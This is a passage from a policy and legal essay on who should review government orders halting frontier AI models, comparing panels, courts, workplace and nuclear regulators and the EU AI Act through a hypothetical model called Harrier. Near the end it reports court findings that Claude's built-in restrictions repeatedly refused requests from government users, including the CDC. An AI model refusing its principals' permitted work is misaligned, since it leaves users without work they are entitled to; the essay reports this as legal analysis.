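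Defenders of the bill can point to several checks. Written findings make it harder for the department to change its reasons later. Lutnick's letter in June gave a reason that had little to do with the actual dispute. A final order under Section 8 would need a factual basis that a judge could compare with the evidence. The department would also have to publish final orders, with redactions for trade secrets, national security and similar matters. But a provisional order would need only a statement of its preliminary basis, and the department would not have to publish it.

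Because the orders expire, the Secretary must act to keep a ban in place. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days and a final order 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding on the current facts. The Secretary also cannot issue a second provisional order against the same conduct without materially different facts. However, the bill doesn't limit the number of renewals, so a Secretary who remained convinced of the danger could keep a model off the market until it was obsolete. The Secretary must lift an order once the developer meets its conditions, but the Secretary decides whether the developer has met them.

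Under the reporting requirement, people with no stake in defending the original order would review it. Four committees, two in each chamber, would receive every order within days, with the reasons and any technical assessment, and could see classified material in an annex. Twice a year the Secretary would have to report on all orders and on the outcomes of hearings and lawsuits. The committees could ask awkward questions, but Section 8 gives them no veto. How hard they pressed would depend on which party controlled them. Democrats will run Congress from January while a Republican president appoints the Secretary, so for now the questions would probably be pointed. They might be much gentler if one party held both Congress and the presidency.

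Court review is the only check that takes the decision out of politicians' hands, but except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until a final one followed. Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days in June, well within the 45 days a provisional order lasts. If the same thing happened under Section 8, it could end before a judge considered whether the model was dangerous. The developer would also have the same incentive as Anthropic to make a deal while its product was unavailable.

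The checks would probably catch a Secretary who gave no reasons or plainly bad ones. They offer much less protection against one who misjudges close evidence, or who has a plausible argument and an ulterior motive.

The need for speed justifies letting the Secretary issue the first order, but it does little to justify letting the Secretary decide a hearing weeks later, when the model is already offline. Another decider with a security clearance could review the intelligence reports.

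Accountability is harder to transfer to an adjudicator. Suppose an adjudicator accepted every fact in the Secretary's finding about Harrier, including the 10% chance of a billion-dollar outage, but thought the risk worth taking. Someone voters could not remove would then have chosen how much danger the country should accept, and the Secretary would probably be blamed if the outage happened. A defender of Section 8 can reasonably insist that the Secretary keep that choice. It is much less clear why the Secretary should also decide questions of fact, such as whether testers got past Harrier's filter 3 or 30 times in 200 attempts.

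## The case for an insulated adjudicator

Supporters of an insulated adjudicator start from an old principle of fairness that whoever makes an accusation should not decide whether it is true. Even honest staff who have spent two months building a case against Harrier will tend to interpret ambiguous test results as evidence for that case, and the Secretary hears about the results from them. An adjudicator from outside the department has no stake in the answer.

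A standing panel could also build up experience, whereas a Secretary might face one or two of these disputes and then leave office. Its members could apply what they learned in one case to the next, for instance that tests on simulated companies without security staff had made an earlier model look more dangerous than it proved to be. They would publish their decisions, so developers could read them before a release. Nobody outside the process can read the White House's private testing framework.

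A panel could also outlast an administration and its changes of mind. Bullock recounts that Trump administration officials dismissed the national-security risks of AI for months, then began to consider mandatory licensing soon after the Mythos announcement. Developers who train models over many months would have trouble planning around such reversals.

The argument from experience depends on a steady supply of cases, though, which frontier AI may not provide. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal law, Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. A panel that heard two disputes a year would learn slowly unless it had other work, such as reviewing the government's test methods between cases. That would keep its members in practice, but a developer who challenged those methods would then be bringing the challenge to the people who had approved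 them.

### What insulation consists of

Lawmakers can protect an adjudicator in several ways, and most real tribunals have some of these protections and lack others.

- Someone other than the official who brings the case appoints the adjudicator. Under Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary names the hearing officer after issuing the order, and so could look for one who agrees with it.
- The adjudicator serves a fixed term, ideally one that doesn't end when the president's does.
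- Nobody can dismiss the adjudicator except for stated causes such as neglect or misconduct. How much of this protection Congress can still grant depends on *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court case about the president's firing of a federal trade commissioner.
- Cases go to adjudicators at random or in rotation, so that nobody can steer Harrier to the judge most likely to rule against it.
- The officials who investigate and prosecute cannot discuss the case with the adjudicator in private.
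- The adjudicator has its own budget and staff.

The Administrative Procedure Act already provides some insulation. In formal hearings, it bars staff who investigated or prosecuted a case from advising on the decision, and it requires agencies to rotate administrative law judges through cases where practicable. But the ban on advising does not apply to the agency head or to applications for a first license. A developer contesting a license refusal under the MONITOR Act might therefore lack this protection unless Congress wrote it into the bill.

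Having its own technical staff may matter more to an adjudicator in AI disputes than in most others. An adjudicator with a secure job but no engineers would have to rely on the department's testers to explain their own tests. Checking the Harrier result properly would take people who can rerun the 20 networks, the computing power to do so, and access to the model.

### Workplace safety: the Labor Department accuses, a separate commission decides

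Congress built most of these protections into workplace safety law in 1970. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, inspects workplaces and cites employers for hazards. If an employer objects, a different agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), decides whether the citation stands. Lawyers call this arrangement split enforcement.

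OSHRC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Budget and Justification* (2026) describes how the commission works. The president appoints three commissioners, with the Senate's consent, for staggered six-year terms. An employer has 15 working days to contest a citation. If it does, the Secretary of Labor sends the file to the commission, and the chief judge assigns the case to an administrative law judge, usually in the nearest office, though complex cases go to judges in rotation. Any commissioner can order a review of the judge's decision, and the commissioners then reconsider all of it, including the facts. If no commissioner orders a review, the decision becomes final.

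The judges are lawyers, and they hear expert witnesses on subjects from soil to neurology. In fiscal year 2025 they closed 1,753 cases, only 23 of them after a hearing. They finished 91% of complex cases within 20 months. That is respectable for litigation but far too slow for a frontier model that competitors may overtake in six months.

In *Martin v. OSHRC* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the Labor Department makes policy when the work is divided this way. If a safety regulation is unclear and the department and the commission read it differently but reasonably, courts should follow the Secretary of Labor's reading, because Congress created the commission to find facts and apply the rules.

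Vacancies stopped the commission from working, without anyone having to fire a commissioner. It needs two members to decide anything, and it has had vacancies since 2021, according to Investigate Midwest's *Federal worker safety commission has zero members as backlog grows* (2025). From April 2023 it had one member. President Biden nominated two more, but the Senate did not confirm them before its 2024 session ended. The last member's term ended in April 2025, and the commission then had no members until November. As of 18 November 2026, Michael Doyle, who would be the second member, was still waiting for a floor vote, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *Nominations*. The commission has therefore lacked a quorum for more than three and a half years.

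The commission had also been down to one member from April 2019 until early 2020, according to National Law Review's *Review Commission Gains Quorum After Senate Confirmations* (2020). In its report for fiscal 2025, OSHRC calculated that it had had fewer than three members for over 75% of the previous five years.

The effects appear in the commission's own figures. The commissioners closed 17 cases in fiscal 2023, none in 2024 and one, through a settlement, in 2025. The average age of their pending cases rose from 12 months to 26.

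A commission with one member can do more damage than an empty one. With no commissioners at the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), nobody can call up a case and the judge's decision becomes final. A sole commissioner can call up a case but cannot decide it (National Law Review, *Jonathan Snare Confirmed to OSHRC*, 2025). In fiscal 2024 the sole commissioner called up 12 cases, all of which stayed undecided. Employers need not fix the alleged hazard while review is pending (Parker Poe, *Senate Approves OSHA Review Commissioner*, 2025), so a hazard that a judge had already confirmed could remain for years.

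A law on frontier AI would have to settle what happens to a stop order when vacancies leave the panel without a quorum. If the order stays in force, Harrier is off the market until the Senate votes on new members. If it lapses, a dangerous model could return because of a vacancy. Congress could avoid both outcomes by letting members serve until their successors arrive, or by sending the dispute straight to a court of appeals whenever the panel lacks a quorum. The commission's judges, who don't need Senate confirmation, kept working throughout, which is a good reason to have an official below the political appointees whose decision can stand without their review.

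Fixed terms also don't change where adjudicators come from. Jonathan Snare, the commission's only member, was deputy and acting solicitor of labor until he joined it, according to OSHRC (2025). The solicitor's office litigates OSHA's cases. Snare spent the 15 years before that job in a private firm's labor and employment practice. People who know a specialised field well have usually worked for one of its sides, and that would be at least as true of frontier AI, where much of the expertise is inside the companies.

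### Nuclear licensing boards

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has its own judges. Its Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards can hear disputes from people with a stake in a reactor application, such as a neighbour who thinks the flood analysis is wrong. Under the Atomic Energy Act, each board has three members, one qualified to run hearings and two with technical or other qualifications that the commission thinks suitable. A hydrologist on the board can question the applicant's hydrologist directly, which a lawyer sitting alone would struggle to do.

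The boards are less insulated than the Review Commission's judges, because the NRC's commissioners can reverse a board's decision and also run the agency whose staff reviewed the application.

The boards now face pressure to work faster. The NRC expects at least 25 applications for new or renewed reactor licenses in the near term, according to Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026). Congress asked for faster licensing in 2024, and President Trump's Executive Order 14300 set tight deadlines. The NRC responded in October 2026 with a rule that sorts contested hearings into three tracks by complexity. It aims to finish most hearings, which had often taken years, within about a year and the simplest in six months, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The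 NRC's March draft of the rule also proposed cutting back discovery, in which each side gets evidence from the other.

The most useful change for AI is that NRC hearings now begin as soon as practicable after a dispute is accepted for hearing, instead of after the staff finish their technical review. An AI panel could likewise start on the argument about Harrier's filter while testers were still running the networks. But the parties may then spend weeks arguing over a staff conclusion that later changes.

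The NRC has made deeper cuts to a separate hearing, which the Atomic Energy Act requires for certain licenses even if nobody objects. The hearing used to follow the staff's safety and environmental review and check whether that review was good enough. Since June 2026 it has taken place 30 days after the agency dockets an application, before the review exists, and the staff facilitator who runs it makes no findings. TMIA, a campaign group, makes this complaint in *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026* (2026). NRC (2026) describes the same change as moving public input earlier. Both descriptions can be true, because people who speak at the start may influence the review but cannot check it before it is done.

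The agency has also narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a standing body of independent experts. In November it limited the committee's reviews to significant safety issues, including those raised by "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change, and it makes sense to focus scarce experts on unfamiliar designs. But the committee is the closest thing in nuclear regulation to the standing panel that AI reformers want, and the agency it advises was able to narrow its role by rule.

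The hearing that the statute required has survived in some form, but the NRC could remove requirements added by regulation without a vote in Congress. In April, for instance, NRC (2026) dropped environmental findings that its predecessor had added to the mandatory hearing after a 1971 court ruling. Even the statutory hearing may not last, because a bill in Congress would abolish it for uncontested licenses, Exchange Monitor (2026) reported. If lawmakers want an AI panel to keep its powers, they should specify in the statute when the panel hears a case, what evidence it can demand and that it must publish its findings.

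### A panel for the facts and the Secretary for the risk

Congress could combine the two designs. A panel of lawyers and AI specialists, appointed from outside the Commerce Department, would find the facts. The Secretary would decide only whether the risk was acceptable, and would have to give written reasons for departing from the panel's findings.

For Harrier, the panel would determine what the model did on the 20 networks, how closely those networks resembled those of real companies, and how well the filter held up. It would also make the forecast, including how many criminal groups would use the model and how much it would help them. The Secretary would use those answers to decide whether the country should accept the risk in exchange for Harrier's help in fixing companies' security holes.

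The hard part is deciding who should make the forecast. Suppose the department puts the chance of a billion-dollar outage at 10% and the panel puts it at 2%. The expected loss is $100 million on the department's figure and $20 million on the panel's. If Harrier's benefits are worth $60 million, choosing between the two figures nearly decides the case. A defender of the Secretary could fairly object that the panel would be making policy and calling it fact-finding.

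But the two percentages are factual claims, however uncertain, and a Secretary who accepts the panel's figure can still stop the model. Many people would pay far more than $20 million to avoid a 2% chance of a catastrophe, and an elected government may agree. The Secretary would have to say so openly instead of writing 10% into the order because 2% looked too weak to justify it.

Panel members' own values can also affect their estimates. A cautious member might report the top of a plausible range as the best estimate. The statute could require the panel to give a range and name the assumption that most affects it, such as "1% to 4%, depending mainly on how many groups get past the filter". The Secretary could then see how uncertain the estimate was.

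Written reasons would let a judge assess why a Secretary departed from the panel's forecast. A Secretary might explain that the panel had not seen an intelligence report showing that a hostile state had already bought access to the model. That would be a good reason, but repeating that the danger was grave would not. In *Universal Camera v. NLRB* (1951), the Supreme Court told judges to consider a hearing examiner's contrary findings when deciding whether substantial evidence supports an agency's decision. Congress could put a similar instruction in an AI bill, so that a court might overturn an order if the Secretary did not explain the departure.

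Congress could go further and make the panel's factual findings binding. This would protect developers better, but it would leave the government unable to stop the release if the panel wrongly cleared a model whose weights were about to be published. As a compromise, Congress could let the Secretary overrule the panel for a limited time, perhaps 90 days, and then require the department to present new evidence.

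The Secretary would still issue the emergency order, since no panel could act within hours. The panel would have to finish its work within the 45 days that a provisional order lasts under Section 8. Nuclear hearings on the new fast track take about four times as long, so an AI panel would need its staff, clearances and computing access in place before a dispute began.

### Independent verification organisations as deciders

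The independent verification organisations that several bills would create might be able to fill the panel's role. A verifier that had spent a year examining Harrier's developer would already know the filter when a dispute began, and could probably find the facts faster than a new government panel.

The trouble is that the developer hires and pays the auditor. Illinois's frontier AI law requires audits but gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors. Bullock argues that under this law, auditors would probably compete for customers by causing them the least difficulty, and little except the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit would discourage a company from choosing a rubber-stamp auditor. He thinks federal rules could prevent this. The June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan called for rules on conflicts of interest, funding disclosure, minimum audit standards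 and the loss of licenses. Khan adds the usual remedies of rotating auditors and having someone other than the developer select them.

Those rules would help, but they would not give verifiers more customers. If five companies supply almost all of a verifier's income, a ruling against one also warns the other four that it could rule against them. A verifier that had referred a model to the Secretary might also be judging its own accusation.

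Khan also doubts that enough qualified verifiers exist. Khan thinks private assessors make sense when the government has too much work to do itself, as with security checks on the cloud services that federal agencies buy. With so few frontier labs, government assessors could be quicker to set up, easier to keep independent and closer to the classified information. The workload might grow as companies produce more versions of their models, so Khan considers a mix of government and private assessors reasonable. Government assessors would have conflicts of interest too, since many would have to come from the labs and might hope to return. Khan recommends recusal rules and cooling-off periods, and notes that the government would still have to compete with the labs' pay.

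A verifier would be more useful to the panel as a witness than as a member. The panel could question Harrier's verifier about what it had seen, then choose a second one and pay it from public funds to repeat the disputed tests. That would remove the most direct conflict of interest, although a firm that hoped to work for the developer next year might still be lenient.

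## The case for the courts

Federal judges already have most of the protections that Congress would have to create for a panel. They hold office for life, Congress cannot cut their pay, and the Secretary of Commerce has no say in which of them hears a case. They also want nothing from the developer, whereas a Secretary may want early access to its next model.

Judges also have to explain their decisions in public. Each side files written arguments, the judge answers them in an opinion, and the loser can appeal. If the government loses, officials must obey the ruling. The hearing officer under the FRONTIER Act can't bind the government, because the Secretary makes the final determination. A court can also settle a legal question for everyone. If Legion LegalTech's suit over the June order had reached an appeals court, developers might now know whether a prompt from abroad counts as an export.

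The value of court review depends on when it happens. Congress could require the government to win in court before blocking a model's release, or it could let an agency block the release and leave the developer to sue.

### Suing before the model stops

Anthropic would require the government to sue to block a release. In June it published a policy framework that would give governments a role in blocking releases, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. On 16 October Politico published a draft bill, based on that framework, that the company had been circulating in Congress.

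*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under the draft, the Commerce Department could not issue a stop order itself but would have to petition a federal court. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Hashim, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the private evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

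That would change the Harrier case substantially. Under Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, a court would accept the department's estimate of a 10% chance of a billion-dollar outage if the department reached it sensibly. Under Anthropic's draft, the judge would hear both sides' experts and form an independent view. Suppose the judge puts the chance at 2%. The outage would still be large enough to meet the threshold, but the judge would have to decide whether a 2% chance makes it foreseeable and imminent, and then weigh it against the $60 million in benefits that Harrier's users would lose. Because the expected loss would be only $20 million, the judge might well allow the release. The judge would then have made the choice that the Secretary's defenders most want to leave to a politician.

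Congress has given courts this role for ordinary goods. Section 12 of the Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 lets the Consumer Product Safety Commission ask a federal district court to declare a product imminently hazardous, meaning that it presents an imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury. The judge can order a recall, refunds or a public warning. The best-known case concerned all-terrain vehicles, which had killed hundreds of riders by the time the government sued the main manufacturers in December 1987. The manufacturers settled at once, agreeing to stop selling three-wheeled models and to offer free training. They did not agree to refund owners. A judge approved the settlement the following spring.

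The consumer law sets no minimum number of victims, so a product that might kill one child can qualify, whereas Anthropic's draft sets the minimum at 51. The Commerce Department would also be asking a judge to act on a forecast, before Harrier had hurt anybody, while the Commission had years of accident reports about all-terrain vehicles by 1987.

### The critics and Anthropic's reply

Safety advocates objected as soon as the draft leaked. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that it would require the judge to consider the harm from blocking a model but not the harm from leaving it on sale. The complaint is fair, but the omission may matter less than it seems. The department must prove the danger to win, and a judge who had just found that a model might kill 51 people would almost certainly consider that when weighing the costs. In a close case, though,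 the instruction would favour release.

Hashim reports that the draft would also stop state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. Calvin's other, more serious charge is that this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law. Hashim sees the draft as a company's attempt to protect itself after a capricious executive branch targeted it. That wish is easy to understand after June, but a rule meant to shield careful developers from an erratic Secretary would also shield reckless ones when the Secretary is sensible.

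Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied in a post that Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces and disputes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace and chemical dangers. Cimino thought the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but accepted that the bar for using it must not be so high that the government never does.

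Mowshowitz thinks the workplace comparison hurts Anthropic's case. Under section 13 of the workplace safety law, the Labor Department asks a district court to restrain an imminent danger, and the judge can issue a temporary order, lasting at most five days, before the employer has heard about the request. In practice, the danger stops before the employer argues its side. Mowshowitz thinks frontier AI needs this more than workplaces do, because some AI disasters would be impossible to undo. The Fable 5 episode shows that the government already acts first, but in an ad hoc way. Mowshowitz would prefer a formal power to halt a model, with the developer able to challenge the halt quickly in court.

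The two men disagree partly about proof and partly about timing, and Congress could treat these separately. A judge might halt Harrier for five days on the department's sworn account alone, then require stronger evidence for each extension. Congress could also leave the judge out of the emergency stage. Federal mine inspectors, for example, can order miners out of a dangerous area immediately, and the mine's operator can contest the order later.

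The draft might not have guaranteed Anthropic review by a judge anyway. Stanciuc reports that the draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, but Cimino said it did not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If Cimino is right, a Secretary who expected to lose in court could send another letter like the 12 June letter.

Anthropic promised to rewrite the section on state law. In early December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that the section was too broad and that the company should not have circulated the text in a form that looked like a finished bill, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Amodei backed mandatory testing, evaluators with access like that of employees, and rules that could delay or block a risky release. These proposals leave open whether an agency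 or a court would order the delay.

### Suing after the agency acts

The main bills in Congress would let the Secretary issue an order first. A judge would then decide whether the order was lawful and reasonable. Three Supreme Court decisions indicate how much discretion this review would leave the agency.

*Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983) involved a forecast over a far longer period than any about AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried reactor waste would have no significant effect on the environment, though it admitted that this was uncertain. An appeals court struck down the rule, but the Supreme Court reversed without dissent. The justices noted that the assumption served a limited purpose and that the commission had overestimated other releases, which helped to offset any error. They also said that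 a court must generally be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. The United States still has no permanent repository for spent fuel from power reactors, so the assumption remains untested.

Government lawyers would surely quote that passage to defend a forecast about Harrier. The justices distinguished such predictions from simple findings of fact, so a judge might examine the department's count of successful attacks on the filter more closely than its guess about how many criminal groups would use the model. This is awkward because the forecast is much the weaker part of the case, and judges would give the least scrutiny to the questions about which the least is known.

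The same deference would protect a Secretary who wrongly cleared a model. In Baltimore Gas, the agency defended an assumption of safety against an environmental group.

Judges now defer less to agencies on the meaning of statutes. Herring boat owners brought *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) after federal officials interpreted a fisheries law as allowing them to make owners pay for the observers their boats had to carry. The Supreme Court overruled a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Judges may still give weight to an agency's view, but they no longer have to accept it.

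Courts' power to interpret statutes for themselves could matter more to a developer than any argument about test results. For instance, whether a competitor's model makes the same help "publicly available" under the July FRONTIER Act is a question about the statute, so a court would give the Secretary's answer only as much weight as its reasoning deserved. Mark and Scher also cite the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. They conclude that an approval system for AI models would need new legislation.

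Congress can return some of this power to the agency. In Loper Bright, the Supreme Court accepted that a statute may give an agency discretion, often through words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", and that a judge then checks only whether the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. A law letting the Secretary block any model whose risks "the Secretary considers unacceptable" would leave a judge little to interpret.

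Of these decisions, *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025) most resembles a dispute over a license. Under a 2009 law, a company needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a new tobacco product, and has to show that selling it is appropriate for the protection of public health. Two companies applied to sell flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes. The FDA refused because it found too little reliable evidence that the flavours helped adult smokers enough to make up for their appeal to children.

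The companies complained that the FDA had changed the test after they applied, since its earlier guidance had suggested that they might not need long-term studies. The full Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, agreed. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the refusals were consistent enough with the guidance, in which the FDA had never committed itself to accepting a particular kind of evidence. But it told the Fifth Circuit to reconsider whether one FDA mistake made any difference. The agency had told applicants that their plans for keeping the products away from children were critical, then did not assess those plans, to save time.

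A developer applying for a license under something like Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act could face the same problem. If it guessed wrong about which tests the government wanted, a court would probably not rule in its favor, even if the guidance had been vague. The developer would have a better chance if officials had called Harrier's filter critical and then declined to examine it. In either case, the judge would not decide whether Harrier was safe.

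### Anthropic against the Department of War

In 2026 two courts had to review a security judgement about Anthropic, an AI company. The dispute was over contract terms, and nobody was trying to take the company's model, Claude, off the general market. The Department of War wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate the company a supply chain risk. The department relied on two statutes, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts.

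The Northern District of California held in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure, and broken both the procurement statute and the Administrative Procedure Act. Judge Rita Lin accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security. The government asked for the most deferential kind of review, in words that echo *Baltimore Gas*. Lin answered that even maximum deference could not help the government, because nothing in the record gave a reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

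Lin reached that conclusion mostly by comparing documents and dates. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, which an official wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The same official was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The government first warned that the company might switch Claude off during a military operation, then dropped the claim because Anthropic has no access to its models once they are running on national security systems. The day after the designation became final, the official emailed the company that a deal was "very close". Judges can look outside the agency's record when there are signs of bad faith, and Lin treated the email as further evidence that the stated reason was a pretext.

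Lin also relied on a 2019 Supreme Court decision that an agency's official explanation must match what the agency is really doing. Lutnick's letter about Fable 5 might have failed that test if export-control law did not exempt it from this kind of review.

Four weeks later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's exclusion from the department's supply chain. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion. Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and a recent argument over an overseas military operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority found that the department had notified Anthropic promptly, given it a fair chance to respond, and acted because of a contract term,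 not the company's opinions.

The courts differed partly because they applied different statutes. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, and Lin did not think a stubborn supplier was an adversary. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" and a longer list of ways to interfere. But the judges also weighed similar facts differently. Lin found that when Claude refused requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. The Washington majority treated refusals of government requests as evidence of a security risk.

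On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to a case summary by Krumins and Ligon (2026), *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They quote the majority's view that the Secretary "did not transgress any limits" on the office's authority, because balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's job.

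That view could reach well beyond military contracts. The July FRONTIER Act would send every challenge to a final stop order to the federal district court in Washington, which has to follow the D.C. Circuit's precedents. A developer could argue that its case is different, since a government normally has more freedom to choose its own suppliers than to forbid a sale to everyone else. But the circuit's leading precedent on AI and security would still favour the Secretary.

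The D.C. Circuit had also refused to pause the exclusion during the case. According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial management of wartime procurement. Harrier's developer would have to persuade the same court that its lost sales outweighed a possible billion-dollar outage, probably before the judges had studied the evidence.

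Even a court win might not put the model back on sale. Lin contrasted Anthropic's case with others in which the D.C. Circuit found only procedural errors. In one of them, the court sent the government's designation of Hesai as a Chinese military company back to the agency for correction but left it in force in the meantime.

Life tenure keeps a president from firing judges, but presidents still choose them. Trump appointed both members of the Washington majority, and President Biden appointed Lin. That pattern would worry a developer who expects neutral judges, though three judges are a small sample and the Washington dissenter, Karen LeCraft Henderson, is also a Republican appointee. The two cases do show that courts are good at catching an official whose reasons don't fit the documents. Neither court had to estimate the chance of a disaster or test a model, so the cases are much weaker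 evidence of how a court would handle an honest disagreement over Harrier.

### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act also lets the regulator act first. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026 under the Act's timetable, a year after developers' duties began. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

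The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then request that the developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission may first hold talks with the developer and make binding any promises the developer offers. The same institution therefore investigates, decides and fines, much as the Secretary would under Section 8, although 27 commissioners normally share responsibility for its decisions.

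A developer can challenge a Commission decision before the General Court, and can then appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. The decision stays in force during the case unless the judges suspend it. The Act gives the EU's courts unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so they can cancel, reduce or increase the amount, but it doesn't give them unlimited jurisdiction over restrictions. On complex technical questions, they traditionally ask whether the regulator got its facts right, followed the procedure and made no obvious error. A judge could therefore change the amount of Harrier's fine but wouldn't normally replace the Commission's estimate of how dangerous Harrier is.

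EU judges can still require officials who reject scientific advice to give scientific reasons. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), they upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, which EU governments had imposed for fear that resistant bacteria would spread to people. The scientific committee advising the governments had not found an immediate risk. The court held that they could depart from the committee's opinion, but only with specific reasons of a scientific standard at least equal to it. The AI Act sets up a panel of independent scientists who can alert the Commission to dangerous models. By the reasoning in *Pfizer*, if the Commission asked that panel about Harrier and rejected its advice, it would have to answer the panel's evidence and could not rely on caution alone.

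## Who may appoint and dismiss the adjudicator

The Constitution gives federal judges life tenure, but Congress has much less freedom to protect people who decide cases inside the executive branch from dismissal, because Article II puts the president in charge of that branch. Article II also sets rules for appointing the branch's officers. Principal officers, such as Cabinet secretaries, must be nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. Inferior officers work under principal officers, and Congress may let the president, a court or the head of a department appoint them without the Senate. In several cases since 2010, the Supreme Court has applied these rules in ways that usually give the president or a Cabinet secretary more control over people who judge disputes.

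### Appointment and the last word

An administrative law judge at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined Raymond Lucia and barred him from the investment business for life for misleading prospective clients. SEC staff, not the commissioners, had chosen the judge. In *Lucia v. SEC* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled for Lucia by seven votes to two. It held that the judge was an officer, whom only the president, a court or the head of a department could appoint, because he held a continuing office, ran trial-like hearings and could issue decisions that became final if the commissioners did not review them. Lucia got a new hearing before a different judge, although the commissioners had by then ratified the first judge's appointment.

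An AI law could easily satisfy this rule, because the Secretary of Commerce can appoint the judge personally. Agencies used to pick most administrative law judges from a ranked list of applicants whom a central personnel office had tested. President Trump ended that system in July 2018, citing the ruling in *Lucia*, so a Secretary who accuses Harrier would now have a much freer choice of the judge who hears the case.

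*United States v. Arthrex* (2021) limited how much power such an appointee can have. After a rival's challenge, three administrative patent judges found Arthrex's patent on a surgical device invalid. The Secretary of Commerce appoints these judges, which is a proper way to appoint inferior officers, but no superior in the executive branch could reverse their decision. Five of the nine justices held that this was unconstitutional, because only a principal officer may make the executive branch's final decision in such a case.

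The lower court had tried to solve the problem by making patent judges easy to fire. The Supreme Court kept their job protection and instead let the director of the Patent and Trademark Office reverse their decisions, a power directors have used since. Seven justices supported this remedy, including some who saw no violation.

Chief Justice John Roberts also objected that the director could already control decisions quietly by picking panel members likely to share the director's views. This left patent owners with neither an impartial panel nor an official who openly took responsibility. The same reasoning supports letting a department head review decisions in AI cases. If a Secretary is going to get the desired result anyway, Congress and the press can more easily criticise a public reversal than a careful choice of panel.

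After *Arthrex*, an AI panel that the Secretary appoints could not have the final say on Harrier within the executive branch. Congress could give the final say to Senate-confirmed members, at the risk of vacancies like those at the workplace safety commission. While that commission had no members, its judges had the final say, which looks a lot like the defect in *Arthrex*. An AI law that let a judge's decision stand during vacancies would be legally safer if it named a substitute reviewer.

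The reviewer may not need the power to change every part of a decision. In *Edmond v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court held that certain military appeals judges were inferior officers even though the court above them could not reweigh facts supported by enough evidence. By analogy, Congress might require the Secretary to accept a panel's well-supported findings about Harrier's filter, as long as the Secretary still decided whether to block the release.

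*Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) shows that calling a panel "independent" may do little to make it independent. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force consists of 16 volunteer medical experts, and most health insurers must cover, free of charge, the services it recommends most strongly. A Texas business with religious objections to covering HIV-prevention drugs sued, arguing that members with so much power needed Senate confirmation.

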